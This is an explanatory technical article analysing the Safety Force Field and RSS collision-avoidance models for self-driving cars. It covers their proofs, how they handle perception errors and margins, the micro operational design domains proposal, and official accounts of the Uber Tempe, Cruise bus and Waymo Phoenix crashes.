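$$\frac{d\rho_{AB}}{dt}=\frac{\partial\rho_{AB}}{\partial x_A}\cdot\frac{dx_A}{dt}+\frac{\partial\rho_{AB}}{\partial x_B}\cdot\frac{dx_B}{dt}$$

Road user A controls the first part and road user B the second. The SFF constraint applies to each part separately. If $s_A$ is the rate at which A's state would change under its safety procedure, A may choose only actions for which

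$$\frac{\partial\rho_{AB}}{\partial x_A}\cdot\frac{dx_A}{dt}\ \le\ \frac{\partial\rho_{AB}}{\partial x_A}\cdot s_A$$

The "force field" in the model's name is the derivative of the potential with respect to the state. It shows which direction of change in the state would reduce the danger fastest.

The proof also requires that the claimed set not grow while a road user carries out its safety procedure. In the example, a car at 30 m/s could stop between 56.25 and 112.5 metres ahead. If it brakes at 8 m/s² for one second, it travels 26 metres and slows to 22 m/s. It can now stop between 56.25 and 86.5 metres from where it began braking, which is within the original range. The safety procedure therefore never increases the potential, so the right-hand side of the constraint is zero or negative.

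If A and B both comply, both parts of the sum are zero or negative, so the potential cannot rise. It starts at zero because the claimed sets are initially apart, and it cannot fall below zero, so it stays there and the sets never overlap. Each road user is always inside its own claimed set, so the road users never touch. In practice, the potential has to start rising slightly before the sets meet, or the constraint would take effect too late.

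As in RSS, the ego vehicle doesn't need to predict what B will do. But if B breaks the rule, B's part can be positive and outweigh anything the ego vehicle does. Nvidia's SFF module can't prevent this because it checks and corrects only the ego vehicle's controls against the constraints. Every other road user has to comply on their own.

### How large the "design margins" are

Ng adds that the proof holds if all road users comply with SFF and if perception and vehicle control are "within expected design margins". The safety procedures include margins for reaction time and for imperfections and delays in the rest of the software, but she gives no figures for these margins.

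According to Nistér and colleagues, SFF allows for measurement errors by calculating with the worst values in the confidence intervals that perception supplies for quantities such as an object's position, shape, speed and acceleration. Suppose perception puts the lead car 60 metres ahead, give or take two metres, at 30 m/s, give or take one. SFF then uses a gap of 58 metres and a lead-car speed of 29 m/s. At the lower speed the lead car can stop in a shorter distance, so the required gap rises from 56.25 to 59.9 metres. That is more than 58, so the follower has to brake. With the measured values alone, it could have carried on.

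The confidence level determines how cautiously the car drives, but Nistér and colleagues do not specify it. A 95 percent interval misses the true value in one of 20 measurements on average, and the proof does not cover those cases.

SFF uses redundancy to handle missed objects, ghost objects, wrong object types and values outside the intervals. It computes its constraints separately for three or more perception systems and allows the actions that the majority permit. With three systems, the car still has to brake if only one misses a pedestrian, and a ghost reported by only one is outvoted. But if two miss the same pedestrian, perhaps because she is wearing dark clothes at night, the car may drive on. How often this happens depends on how independent the systems' failures are, which the proof doesn't address. Nistér and colleagues give no error rates.

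In a patent application, *Safety Procedure Analysis for Obstacle Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nister, Lee and colleagues, 2019), the same four engineers also describe a margin for delay. They suggest running the calculation for the current time plus an estimated latency, either preset or derived from the vehicle's past data.

Nvidia's *Safety Force Field Workflow*, a guide for developers who used the SFF module, includes a setting, off by default, that enlarges the claimed sets to allow for reaction time and imprecise control. The module considers only objects within 120 metres. At 30 m/s, a car braking at 4 m/s² needs 112.5 metres to stop for a stationary object, which leaves 7.5 metres to spare, a distance the car covers in a quarter of a second. Nvidia marked this release for test and development only, so its settings may not be used in any car on sale. But like the other SFF documents,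 the guide lets developers add margins without specifying how large they must be.

### Lanes, steering and open ground

On a real road, SFF needs two dimensions for space and one for time, so claimed sets become volumes. The safety procedure also includes steering to reduce sideways movement as quickly as possible. On a motorway, this means following the curve of the lane, or lining up with the road if the car is changing lanes. In a car park or on a road without markings, it can mean driving straight ahead or holding the steering wheel still. The rest of the calculation is the same in both settings.

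Nistér and colleagues object that checking distances along and across the road separately, as RSS does, rules out a common manoeuvre. In a slow queue, a driver changing lanes has to nose in diagonally. For a while, the car is partly in the path of the vehicle behind it in the new lane and isn't clear of it either lengthwise or sideways. SFF permits the manoeuvre because the two vehicles' claimed sets are short at low speed and can pass each other without overlapping. The objection seems fair for RSS distances applied in their basic form. But checking both directions together takes more computing power than RSS, which needs only a short formula for each road user. Ng says that Nvidia runs the SFF check on graphics processors.

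The perturbation analysis also covers steering. If a car is cutting in too closely in front of another, braking while swerving away is better for the car behind than just braking. The car cutting in should steer back, and it may accelerate, because that also reduces the overlap. The software can display the result as an image with steering on the horizontal axis and acceleration on the vertical axis, where red marks the forbidden combinations. It picks the permitted combination closest to what the driving policy had planned. If there are vehicles on both sides, the safety procedure may be the only action left, but SFF always permits it.

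RSS includes right of way in its rules, whereas SFF leaves it to a separate layer of software. If a cyclist who should have waited rides out in front of the ego vehicle, SFF requires the vehicle to brake, whatever the signs or lights show. Nistér and colleagues don't want basic collision avoidance to depend on reading a traffic light or map correctly. This removes one source of semantic errors, since a red light misread as green cannot switch SFF off.

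A car can obey SFF and still drive badly. It could enter a junction and stop there, blocking everyone, because SFF always allows a car to stand still. Nistér and colleagues define yielding as leaving enough room that the other road user never comes under an SFF constraint. They admit that yielding is harder to define precisely than avoiding a collision.

SFF still depends on the type of each object, because different road users have different safety procedures. An inattentive pedestrian might run in any direction, so SFF allows her "safety procedure" to be running anywhere as fast as possible, and the ego vehicle must keep clear of every spot she could reach. If perception misclassified a child as a post, SFF would give the child the claimed set of a post, which assumes no movement. Where walls or parked cars block the view, SFF assumes, much as RSS does, that a road user is hidden there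 and moving at a reasonable speed.

### Mobileye's objections

A week after the launch, Mobileye's *Innovation Requires Originality* (2019) criticized SFF and Nvidia's claim that it was the first model of its kind. Mobileye called SFF a close replica of RSS. It said SFF had renamed the proper response the "safety procedure", the dangerous situation an "unsafe situation" and the danger threshold a "critical moment", and had kept all five RSS rules. Mobileye also wrote that Nvidia had approached it in 2018 about working together on safety and had then backed out.

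The dates do not show who had the idea first. Mobileye published RSS in 2017, and Nistér and colleagues date their full mathematical paper on SFF to the same year. The earliest filing behind Nvidia's patent application is from 2 February 2018.

The models overlap. In the car-following example they require the same distance, apart from the response time, and both companies use the phrase "right of way is given, not taken". But Mobileye's list of matching terms leaves out some differences. RSS requires the car to carry out the proper response, whereas SFF also allows actions that do better than the safety procedure. RSS also has no equivalent of SFF's single volume in space and time, which is why the two models can disagree about the diagonal lane change.

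Mobileye's second charge was that Nvidia had left out the most important part, the exact response required of the car, which an engineer needs in order to use a safety model. Mobileye found only one example of a safety procedure in the SFF paper and considered it too simple to produce useful driving. This charge is stronger than the first, because the proof works for any procedure under which the claimed set does not grow and so does not determine how hard a car should brake. Nvidia's developer guide offers three steering patterns (hold the wheel, go straight or follow the road), but neither it nor the introduction gives a braking rate. Without one, nobody outside the company can calculate how much room a car running SFF would leave.

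### An independent version in a simulator

Suk, Kim and colleagues (2022) at Yonsei University in South Korea met this problem when they wrote their own version of SFF for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, in *Rationale-aware Autonomous Driving Policy utilizing Safety Force Field implemented on CARLA Simulator*. They wrote their own because Nvidia gave its software only to approved users and kept the source code private. To calculate the safety potential they needed claimed sets, and to calculate those they needed a safety procedure, which they did not have.

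They solved this by training a neural network to predict the claimed sets. The network takes the states of all the vehicles and an overhead map, and outputs the forward and sideways accelerations that make up each vehicle's claimed set. The training data came from the simulator, where every vehicle's true state is known. The program then smooths the edges of the sets and uses the area of their overlap as the safety potential.

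Nvidia's SFF overrides a separate driving policy in an emergency. Suk and colleagues thought this would make the driving abrupt, so they used the potential to control the car all the time. One controller sets the acceleration from the potential, and another steers along an imaginary centre line.

They tested the car on a small-town map with nine crossroads and 50 other vehicles. At higher "aggression" levels, the other drivers more often ignored traffic lights and changed lanes without regard for their surroundings. They ran each combination 50 times. Each run lasted 5,000 time steps or until the car crashed. The table gives the average number of destinations reached, followed by the average number of steps without an accident.

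| Aggression of other drivers | CARLA's autopilot | RSS version | SFF version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 / 1,690 | 0.30 / 2,115 | 1.40 / 2,495 |
| Low | 0.86 / 1,506 | 0.40 / 2,427 | 1.36 / 2,287 |
| Intermediate | 0.78 / 1,436 | 0.26 / 2,173 | 1.24 / 2,050 |
| High | 0.52 / 1,332 | 0.44 / 2,594 | 1.00 / 1,886 |

The SFF car reached between two and five times as many destinations as the RSS car. It also went longer without an accident when the other drivers behaved well, but the RSS car did better at the other three levels of driver behavior. This looks like the usual tradeoff between safety and permissiveness (how much normal driving a rule allows), although the cars also had different driving policies.

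None of the cars was safe. An average of 2,495 steps out of 5,000 means that at least 26 of the 50 runs ended in a crash, even with well-behaved traffic. The other averages in the table also imply crashes in at least half the runs. These crashes don't contradict the SFF theorem, because its conditions did not hold. The simulated drivers did not follow SFF. The rule model itself also contained an unproven component, a neural network that learned to predict claimed sets from examples, and nothing ensures that those predicted sets never grow during braking.

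### Whether Nvidia still uses SFF

Nvidia's *Self-Driving Safety Report*, from 2022 or later, contains a diagram of the company's driving software with a component labelled "Behavior (SFF)". The main text of the 2025 edition does not mention SFF. It describes a move towards end-to-end networks and introduces Halos, a safety programme that covers everything from chips to simulation and includes an "advanced algorithmic safety layer".

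A product brief from Nvidia (2025) describes how that layer fits in. An end-to-end network proposes a plan, while a modular system with separate perception, prediction and planning runs beside it. The modular system provides safety guardrails and a fallback plan. The car follows either the network's validated plan or the fallback. Nvidia uses this kind of arrangement in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, where a "classical safety stack" runs in parallel with the main driving network.

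The 2026 documents are similar. In a June post on robotaxis, Nvidia describes deterministic, rule-based functions that act as guardrails for AI models, along with automatic emergency braking and collision warnings. Nvidia's web page *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* pairs the company's Alpamayo driving model with "independent safety checks". Nvidia designed SFF to check another system's plan, but neither source names SFF or states which rules the checks apply. Some of the SFF code may survive under another name, but Nvidia no longer publicly claims that a proof like the one from 2019 covers its current cars.

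Nvidia's public safety argument is now largely statistical. In *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, Topan, Anand and colleagues aim for evidence that a car causes no more than one death in every 10 million to 100 million hours of driving. They still use some formal methods, such as a calculation of which obstacles matter for safety, but they use them to analyse test results. One of their sample requirements for perception allows a driverless car one camera error in 10,000 hours, counting only errors in detecting obstacles that matter for lane changes. By their rule of thumb, showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 30,000 hours of driving without such an error.

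## The 2019 Koopman, Osyk and Weast study: what wrong or uncertain inputs do to the proof

Neither the RSS proof nor the SFF proof covers what happens when its inputs are wrong. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* examined this question for RSS in 2019. Philip Koopman and Beth Osyk worked at Edge Case Research, a safety company in Pittsburgh. Jack Weast worked at Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time and paid for the research. The study was part of a joint project to check RSS from outside and improve it, so its criticisms come from people who wanted the model to succeed.

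Koopman, Osyk and Weast mainly argue that a car using RSS as a safety check needs correct measurements as well as correct physics. They confirmed the distance formula for common situations and corrected it for a case it had left out. But they found that uncertainty about the inputs makes it hard to keep the safety guarantee while leaving the car enough freedom to be useful.

### Sensor noise and wrong models

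The study separates two kinds of uncertainty. The first is random sensor noise. A radar might measure the speed of a car doing 30 m/s as 30.4, then 29.7, then 30.1. The second comes from a lack of knowledge. A sensor may always read 2 m/s too high, or the software may assume the road is dry when it is icy.

Averaging nine independent readings cuts the random error to a third. But at ten readings a second, the eight extra readings take 0.8 seconds, and adding that delay to the response time raises the safe distance in the 30 m/s example from 79.1 to 117.3 metres. Some chance also always remains that a run of bad readings will cause a crash. Safety engineers often aim for failure rates as low as one in a billion hours, and Koopman, Osyk and Weast doubt that a car can take enough readings to reach that rate in the time it has to react.

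Averaging does not correct a wrong model. If a sensor always reads 2 m/s too high, the average of a thousand readings is also 2 m/s too high. Most of the study's examples concern brakes and road surfaces, but a pedestrian missing from the world model is the same kind of error. A network that misses a pedestrian in one frame may miss the same pedestrian in further frames.

### Errors in the 79.1-metre example

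In the example, both cars are travelling at 30 m/s. The ego vehicle may accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the lead car brakes at 8 m/s². Suppose the ego vehicle treats its readings as correct and begins its proper response when it measures a gap of 79.1 metres. The table shows the effect of one wrong reading if everything else is as bad as RSS allows.

| Reading | Truth | Distance needed | Shortfall | Speed at impact |
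|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of 79.1 m | 74.1 m | 79.1 m | 5.0 m | 6.3 m/s |
| Lead car at 30 m/s | 28 m/s | 86.4 m | 7.3 m | 7.6 m/s |
| Ego vehicle at 30 m/s | 31 m/s | 87.5 m | 8.4 m | 8.2 m/s |
| Lead car at 30 m/s | stationary | 135.4 m | 56.3 m | 21.2 m/s |
| No car | a car | none calculated | no limit | up to full speed |

An error in the ego vehicle's speed changes the required following distance by more than twice as much per metre per second as an error in the lead car's speed. The ego vehicle brakes more gently and takes longer to stop, so each extra metre per second adds more to its stopping distance.

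Small shortfalls in distance also cause harder crashes than one might expect. A car loses most of its speed near the end of its braking distance, so a car braking at 4 m/s² that runs out of road one metre before it would have stopped is still travelling at 2.8 m/s, or 10 km/h.

In the fourth row, a crash can happen without bad behaviour from anyone else. A car has broken down in the lane, and the perception system detects it but reports its speed as 30 m/s. The rule therefore does not require the ego vehicle to brake until the gap is down to 79.1 metres. If the ego vehicle then accelerates for half a second and brakes at only 4 m/s², as the rule permits, it hits the stationary car at about 76 km/h. If it brakes at 8 m/s² instead, it stops almost four metres short. The outcome of a wrong input therefore depends on how much better the car performs than the worst case the rule allows.

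Engineers can add a margin for the smaller errors. Suppose they know that the measured gap is never more than 2 metres too long, the lead car's measured speed never more than 1 m/s too high and the ego vehicle's measured speed never more than 0.5 m/s too low. To cover the worst combination of these errors, the measured gap must be 89.0 metres instead of 79.1. With five-metre cars, the lane would carry about 1,150 cars an hour instead of 1,280. Losing that capacity to restore the proof seems reasonable, provided the three limits are correct.

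For the stationary car, the margin would have to be 56 metres, which is equivalent to assuming that every car in front can stop instantly. The lane would then carry about 770 cars an hour.

A safety margin can absorb a perception error only if the object has been detected and placed in the right lane, and the error has a known limit that is small compared with the safe distance. A margin doesn't help with a missed car, because there is no distance to enlarge. It also doesn't help when perception places a stationary car in the next lane, because the rule for following then doesn't apply to that car.

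The proof still holds when errors are in the cautious direction. If a ghost object appears 60 metres ahead, the ego vehicle brakes unnecessarily, but under RSS the driver behind should have kept enough distance. Koopman objects to judging safety this way in *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*. He imagines a robotaxi that brakes unexpectedly and has twice the crash rate of human drivers, always because somebody runs into the back of it. Never being at fault would not make its passengers any safer. The post is about crash statistics and does not discuss RSS, but the objection applies to any rule meant to keep the ego vehicle from causing a collision.

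### When the car behind has better brakes

The original formula compares where the two vehicles stop. Koopman, Osyk and Weast found that this can miss a collision before they stop. If the ego vehicle has much better brakes than the vehicle in front, its calculated path can run through that vehicle's rear bumper and still end behind it.

Suppose the ego vehicle follows a loaded lorry at 30 m/s. The lorry can brake at no more than 4 m/s², and the ego vehicle will brake at 8 m/s² or more. The other values are as before. The ego vehicle needs 75.3 metres to stop and the lorry needs 112.5, so the formula gives a negative minimum gap. RSS rounds this up to zero, which makes any gap seem safe.

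But the lorry starts braking half a second earlier. By the time the ego vehicle reacts, the lorry has slowed to 28 m/s, the ego vehicle has sped up to 31 m/s, and the gap has shrunk by 0.75 metres. The ego vehicle now slows faster than the lorry, but it takes another 0.75 seconds to match the lorry's speed, and the gap shrinks by a further 1.125 metres as it does. If the gap was less than 1.9 metres at the start, the two collide while both are moving.

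The correction adds up these two losses. Let $\Delta v$ be the difference between the two speeds at the end of the response time:

$$\Delta v=(v_r-v_f)+(a_{\text{max,accel}}+a_{\text{max,brake}})\,\rho$$

The gap must then be at least

$$(v_r-v_f)\rho+\tfrac{1}{2}(a_{\text{max,accel}}+a_{\text{max,brake}})\,\rho^2+\frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2(a_{\text{min,brake}}-a_{\text{max,brake}})}$$

The safe distance is the larger of this value and the one from the original formula. The correction applies only if the car behind is still faster after the response time and brakes harder than the lorry. It assumes that both vehicles are still moving when their speeds match. If the lorry is travelling at only 15 m/s at the start, it stops before then, and the corrected equation gives 48.8 metres when 47.2 would be enough, so it errs on the side of safety.

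This does not refute the original theorem, because its proof assumes that the follower brakes less hard than the leader. Hasuo calls this assumption crucial, and the computer-checked proof by Strauss and Mitsch includes it as a precondition. The assumption holds if a car uses a single cautious set of braking values for all traffic, such as 4 m/s² for itself and 8 m/s² for every other vehicle. It can fail once the car adapts the values to the vehicle in front, as a manufacturer might do to shorten the gaps.

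Adapting the values creates a new way for perception errors to cause a crash. Suppose perception measures a vehicle's position and speed correctly but mistakes a large van that can brake at 8 m/s² for a lorry. The safe distance is then 19.1 metres, not the 1.9 metres calculated for a lorry. At the shorter gap, the ego vehicle runs into the van at a closing speed of 5 m/s.

### What worst-case values cost

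RSS also uses numbers that no camera can measure directly, such as how hard the car in front can brake. Koopman, Osyk and Weast list things that can raise this above the factory figure, including better tyres, new brakes and the strength of the driver's leg. Most cars cannot brake harder than 1g (9.8 m/s²), but some tyres grip well enough to exceed it, so a strict proof can assume that limit only if there are also restrictions on which tyres people may fit.

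The ego vehicle's own braking is uncertain too. Brakes can weaken when they overheat or get wet in a puddle. On a bend, the tyres use part of their grip to turn the car. If they can supply 0.7g in total and the bend takes 0.5g, only about 0.49g is left for braking. On a downhill gradient of 10 percent with a friction coefficient of 0.1, which is plausible on ice, full braking only balances gravity, so the car never stops and no following distance is long enough.

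Conditions can also differ between two cars on the same stretch of road. The study describes a lead car braking hard in cleared tyre tracks while the car behind, slightly to one side, has its wheels on ice. An average friction value for the road would be wrong for both.

To show what this does to RSS, the study calculates safe distances for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a response time of half a second and acceleration of up to 0.3g during it. It divides braking ability into ranges and uses the worst values in each. These are some of the results, in metres:

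| Lead car's hardest braking | Ego vehicle brakes at 0.05–0.1g | 0.3–0.4g | 0.6–1.0g | 1g or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.3g | 621.0 | 25.7 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.7–1.0g | 695.3 | 100.1 | 40.5 | 16.7 |
| 1g or more | 727.2 | 131.9 | 72.4 | 48.6 |

The shortest distance, 1.4 metres, comes from the corrected equation; the original formula would give zero. The longest, 727.2 metres, is for an ego vehicle on ice behind a car whose braking has no upper limit, so the calculation assumes that car can stop instantly.

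The ego vehicle's grip accounts for most of the spread in following distance. When the ego vehicle is on ice, changing the lead car's braking from the weakest range to the strongest adds 17 percent to the distance. When the lead car's braking is in the strongest range, moving the ego vehicle from ice to the best grip divides the distance by 15.

A manufacturer who wanted one distance safe in every condition in the table would have to choose 727.2 metres, and a lane of five-metre cars would then carry about 120 cars an hour. In a more ordinary case, with the lead car at 0.7–1.0g and the ego vehicle at 0.6–1.0g, 40.5 metres is enough and the lane carries nearly 2,000. Koopman, Osyk and Weast conclude that other road users would not tolerate icy-hill distances on a warm summer day. Milder values for everyday use solve that problem, but then the proof no longer covers the icy hill.

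### Micro operational design domains

A self-driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed to work in, such as certain roads, speeds and kinds of weather. Koopman, Osyk and Weast propose dividing it into many smaller domains, called micro operational design domains, or μODDs. Each is strictly limited, for example to flat, dry road at 54 to 56 miles per hour, or to hills with possible ice.

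Within each μODD, the car uses the worst values that the domain's limits allow, and engineers prove RSS safety for those values. Each cell of the table is in effect a small domain with its own safe distance. The car estimates the current conditions and switches cells as they change. Rare conditions can share one large, cautious domain, which saves engineering effort. When conditions fall outside all the normal domains, the car switches to a defensive one, in which it usually comes to a stop.

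Besides weather and brakes, the limits of a μODD can cover which obstacles to expect, which manoeuvres the car will attempt or which of its parts have failed. Engineers can also test the calculated worst case of each μODD on a track to see whether a real car stops in time.

The proposal keeps probability out of the proof. Inside a μODD, the theorem holds with certainty if the real conditions are within the limits. The only uncertainty is whether the car has picked the right domain. To judge this, the researchers suggest a Bayesian approach, in which the car starts from an expectation and revises it as evidence comes in. For example, the chance of a child running into the road is low in the middle of the night and higher when children are nearby. If a ball rolls into the street, the car should slow right down, expecting a child to follow. Near freezing, it should allow for ice on a bridge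 before detecting any.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast decided against describing each measurement by a probability distribution and passing the distributions through the RSS formula, because this could give up much of the benefit of a formal proof. They were equally critical of setting a "worst" value that is only probably the worst, which in their view just hides the problem. If a measurement has normally distributed noise and engineers allow for three standard deviations, about one reading in 740 will still be wrong by more than that in the dangerous direction. At ten independent readings a second, this happens every 74 seconds on average, and the proof does not cover those moments, as with SFF's confidence intervals. Soon afterwards, Weast and other researchers nevertheless built probability into RSS itself, in a version called PURSS.

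The study leaves the mathematics of switching between domains to future work. This is a large gap because all the risk now lies in the switching. If a car picks a dangerously wrong domain once in 10,000 hours (an invented figure), it can meet a target of one fatal accident in a billion hours only if at most one in 100,000 of those mistakes is fatal. The study gives no method for estimating either rate.

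### Choosing the right domain is itself a perception task

Koopman, Osyk and Weast anticipate the objection that μODDs merely move uncertainty from one place to another, and reply that they put it into a form that is easier to handle on real roads. This is a good answer for road conditions, because ice and rain usually cover more than one spot and last longer than one sensor reading. Weather reports, maps and other cars can warn of them, and a car can test its grip by braking lightly now and then. When in doubt, it can choose the more cautious domain and lose only some time.

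Even so, choosing the wrong domain can be worse than a wrong measurement. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s and picks the ordinary domain, with a following distance of 40.5 metres, but its wheels are on ice that allows only 0.1g of braking. According to the study's table, it needs 338.2 metres. If the lead car has good grip and brakes at 1g, the ego vehicle hits it at 24 m/s, even though every calculation within the chosen domain was correct.

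The proposal does much less for missed objects. A parked car can prompt a switch to a domain that allows for hidden children, but nothing prompts a switch when the network fails to detect a pedestrian in plain view. The only domain that would cover her is one in which an undetected person might be standing anywhere, and a car in that domain could hardly move. Dividing up the domain helps if the software detects that its vision is poor, say because of fog or a failed camera, since it can then switch to a slower domain.

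In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) write that a safe stop can be complicated, but that recognising when a car has left its operating limits is even harder. Systems that learn from examples struggle to recognise important things missing from their training data. For example, a network trained on too few people in yellow may not recognise a construction worker in yellow clothing as someone directing traffic, or even as a person. The car would then have no reason to leave its ordinary domain. μODDs therefore move the perception problem from the distance formula to the choice of domain, where the same kind of network may make mistakes.

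Koopman had made a similar distinction in a keynote abstract in February 2019, before the study appeared. He wrote that a simple, deterministic checker might make planning safe, but that validating learned perception would be "more problematic". In a 2020 blog post, *Motion Metrics (Metrics Episode 7)*, he returned to RSS and Nvidia's model and accepted that mathematical guarantees against collisions can work if their assumptions are correct. He added that on a crowded city street, with pedestrians waiting at the kerb, it may be impossible to prove that the car could always stop in time. He also suggested a compromise that RSS does not make, in which regulators might accept slightly shorter gaps if the worst result were a very rare bump at less than one mile per hour.

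Koopman has since turned from particular formulas to the conditions attached to any safety argument. In *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, Koopman (2025) questions the usual definition of a safety case. That definition refers to a given operating environment, but real environments change and nobody can define them completely. In his June 2025 slides for *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, he asked who or what deals with a departure from that environment. Both points apply to his earlier proposal, because a μODD is a given operating environment on a small scale.

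Other specialists share the concern. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) reports on a seminar that Koopman helped to organise. The participants agreed that formal methods suit decision-making, monitors and safety wrappers, and that formal models of neural networks are unlikely to become feasible. They also called the industry's poorly specified and inconsistent operational design domains a critical issue. μODDs would require companies to specify many more domains, and far more precisely.

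Statistical evidence has a similar weakness. In September 2026, the podcast episode *Limitations of Robotaxi Safety Claims with Phil Koopman* warned that a good record so far does not prove that robotaxis will be safe in new cities with different conditions. A company that relies on crash statistics instead of a proof still has to know whether the new conditions resemble those in which the statistics were collected.

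## Crashes in which an object was detected but misread

Koopman, Osyk and Weast worked mainly with calculated examples, but official records of real crashes describe similar errors in detail. In Tempe in 2018, San Francisco in 2023 and Phoenix in 2023, self-driving cars detected something ahead of them and then got its type or movement wrong. There is no public evidence that any of these cars ran RSS or SFF. The crashes therefore test the proofs' assumption of correct perception, not the two products, and there are far too few to give an error rate.

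### Tempe, March 2018: a pedestrian who kept changing type

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental driving software hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a dry, lit road at a place with no crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 45 mph (20 m/s) with a human operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline of what the software recorded:

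| Seconds before impact | Type | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | other (from lidar, as are all later entries) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | driving along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and driving along the left lane |
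| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | riding along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane and fully in its path |

She was walking from left to right the whole time, and the software never predicted that. It also never classified her as a pedestrian.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains how each change of type affected her predicted path. The software based its predictions on an object's earlier positions and on a goal that depended on its type. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, was normally given the goal of following it. When an object's type changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions, so it ignored several seconds of evidence that she was crossing the road. Objects of type "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly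 in the car's path. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking.

Assigning the wrong type was a semantic error in perception, and it led to a prediction error, the wrong path. RSS and SFF don't use predicted paths, so neither would have relied on the guess that a bicycle follows its lane. They do need each object's current speed, which lidar software usually calculates by comparing positions over time. When the lidar first detected her, the software couldn't determine her speed because it treated her as a new object, although the radar had estimated a speed 0.4 seconds earlier. For the later changes in classification, the NTSB records only that the tracking history was unavailable, so it isn't certain what speed RSS or SFF would have received in this car.

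The wrong inputs to a rule model would have been the pedestrian's object type and, at least for part of the time, her sideways speed. A car travelling at 20 m/s needs 50 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s². By the NTSB's figures, Uber's car was 50 metres from her about 2.7 seconds before impact. SFF allows for a pedestrian running in any direction, so it would have required braking by then if the world model had contained a pedestrian. Instead, the world model contained either a stationary unknown object beside the car's path or a vehicle driving along the next lane, both of which a car can safely pass.

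A modest margin on her position would not have helped in time, because at a walking pace of 1.4 m/s she was still nearly four metres to the left of the point of impact when the car was 50 metres away from it. A margin of 1.4 m/s on her sideways speed would have been enough, but the software would have had to apply it to every unknown object. Since the car takes five seconds to stop, it would have had to brake for any signpost or dustbin within seven metres of its path.

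### Why Uber's car did not brake hard

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency. Uber was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator was supposed to deal with real emergencies, but the software did not alert her when the delay began.

After the delay, the software could brake at up to 7 m/s², but only if this would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. The car had a little over 20 metres left when the delay began. If it had braked at the full 7 m/s² immediately, it would have hit her at roughly 20 mph instead of 39. This failure was in the response rather than in perception, but Uber had designed the response to limit braking for objects that weren't there, which also weakened braking for real ones.

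Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. But the simulations assumed ideal sensors, so the result, much like the RSS and SFF proofs, depends on correct perception.

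Although the system misclassified the victim, the NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when reclassifying it, and removed the one-second delay. It then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version. According to the results Uber gave the NTSB, the new software classified the woman correctly at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and started braking more than four seconds before that time. Uber made other changes too and knew what the test would contain, so this is weak evidence about how the new version would handle other pedestrians. But it suggests that the sensors had collected enough information and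 that the original software had misread it.

### San Francisco, March 2023: the hidden half of a bus

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus at about 10 mph. No one was injured. The bus was articulated, with two sections connected by a flexible joint.

Cruise described the crash in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), a recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency. Manufacturers write these filings, so the explanation is Cruise's own. As the bus pulled out from a stop, the car detected both of its sections. The bus then moved into the car's lane, and its rear section hid the front one. When the bus slowed down, the software calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it,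 so the car braked too late.

Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* adds that the car reacted to the predicted movement of the bus's front section, which it could no longer see, instead of the actual movement of the rear section. The software had correctly recognised that the bus could bend. A simpler program that treated the rear section as an ordinary vehicle might have braked in time.

Cruise calls this a prediction error in both documents. If that is the whole explanation, RSS might have prevented the crash. The RSS following rule, given the correct distance to the rear of the bus and the correct current speed, would have required braking regardless of where the software expected the front section to go.

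But the record doesn't show whether the speed in the world model was right. Tracking software commonly combines each new measurement with a prediction based on earlier ones, so a wrong assumption about the front section could also have distorted the estimated speed of the rear. In that case, RSS would have received the wrong speed for the vehicle in front, which is a measurement error.

A slightly longer following distance could have covered such an error at city speeds. Neither document gives the speeds before the crash, so this example assumes that the car and the bus were both travelling at 8 m/s. With the parameters of the RSS example, the safe distance is 10.4 metres behind a bus moving at that speed and 14.4 metres behind a stationary one. If the bus had stopped but the world model still represented it as moving at 8 m/s, a car at the shorter distance could have hit it at up to 5.7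 m/s (13 mph). An extra 4 metres would have prevented this, but the same kind of error at 30 m/s requires an extra 56 metres.

Cruise had introduced the faulty feature on 12 January 2023 and updated all its cars on 25 March, two days after the crash. The recall covered 300 vehicles.

### Phoenix, December 2023: two cars hit the same pickup

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup truck backwards and at an angle along the central turning lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane to the right. A Waymo car came up behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck did not stop, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speeds, neither car had passengers, and nobody was hurt.

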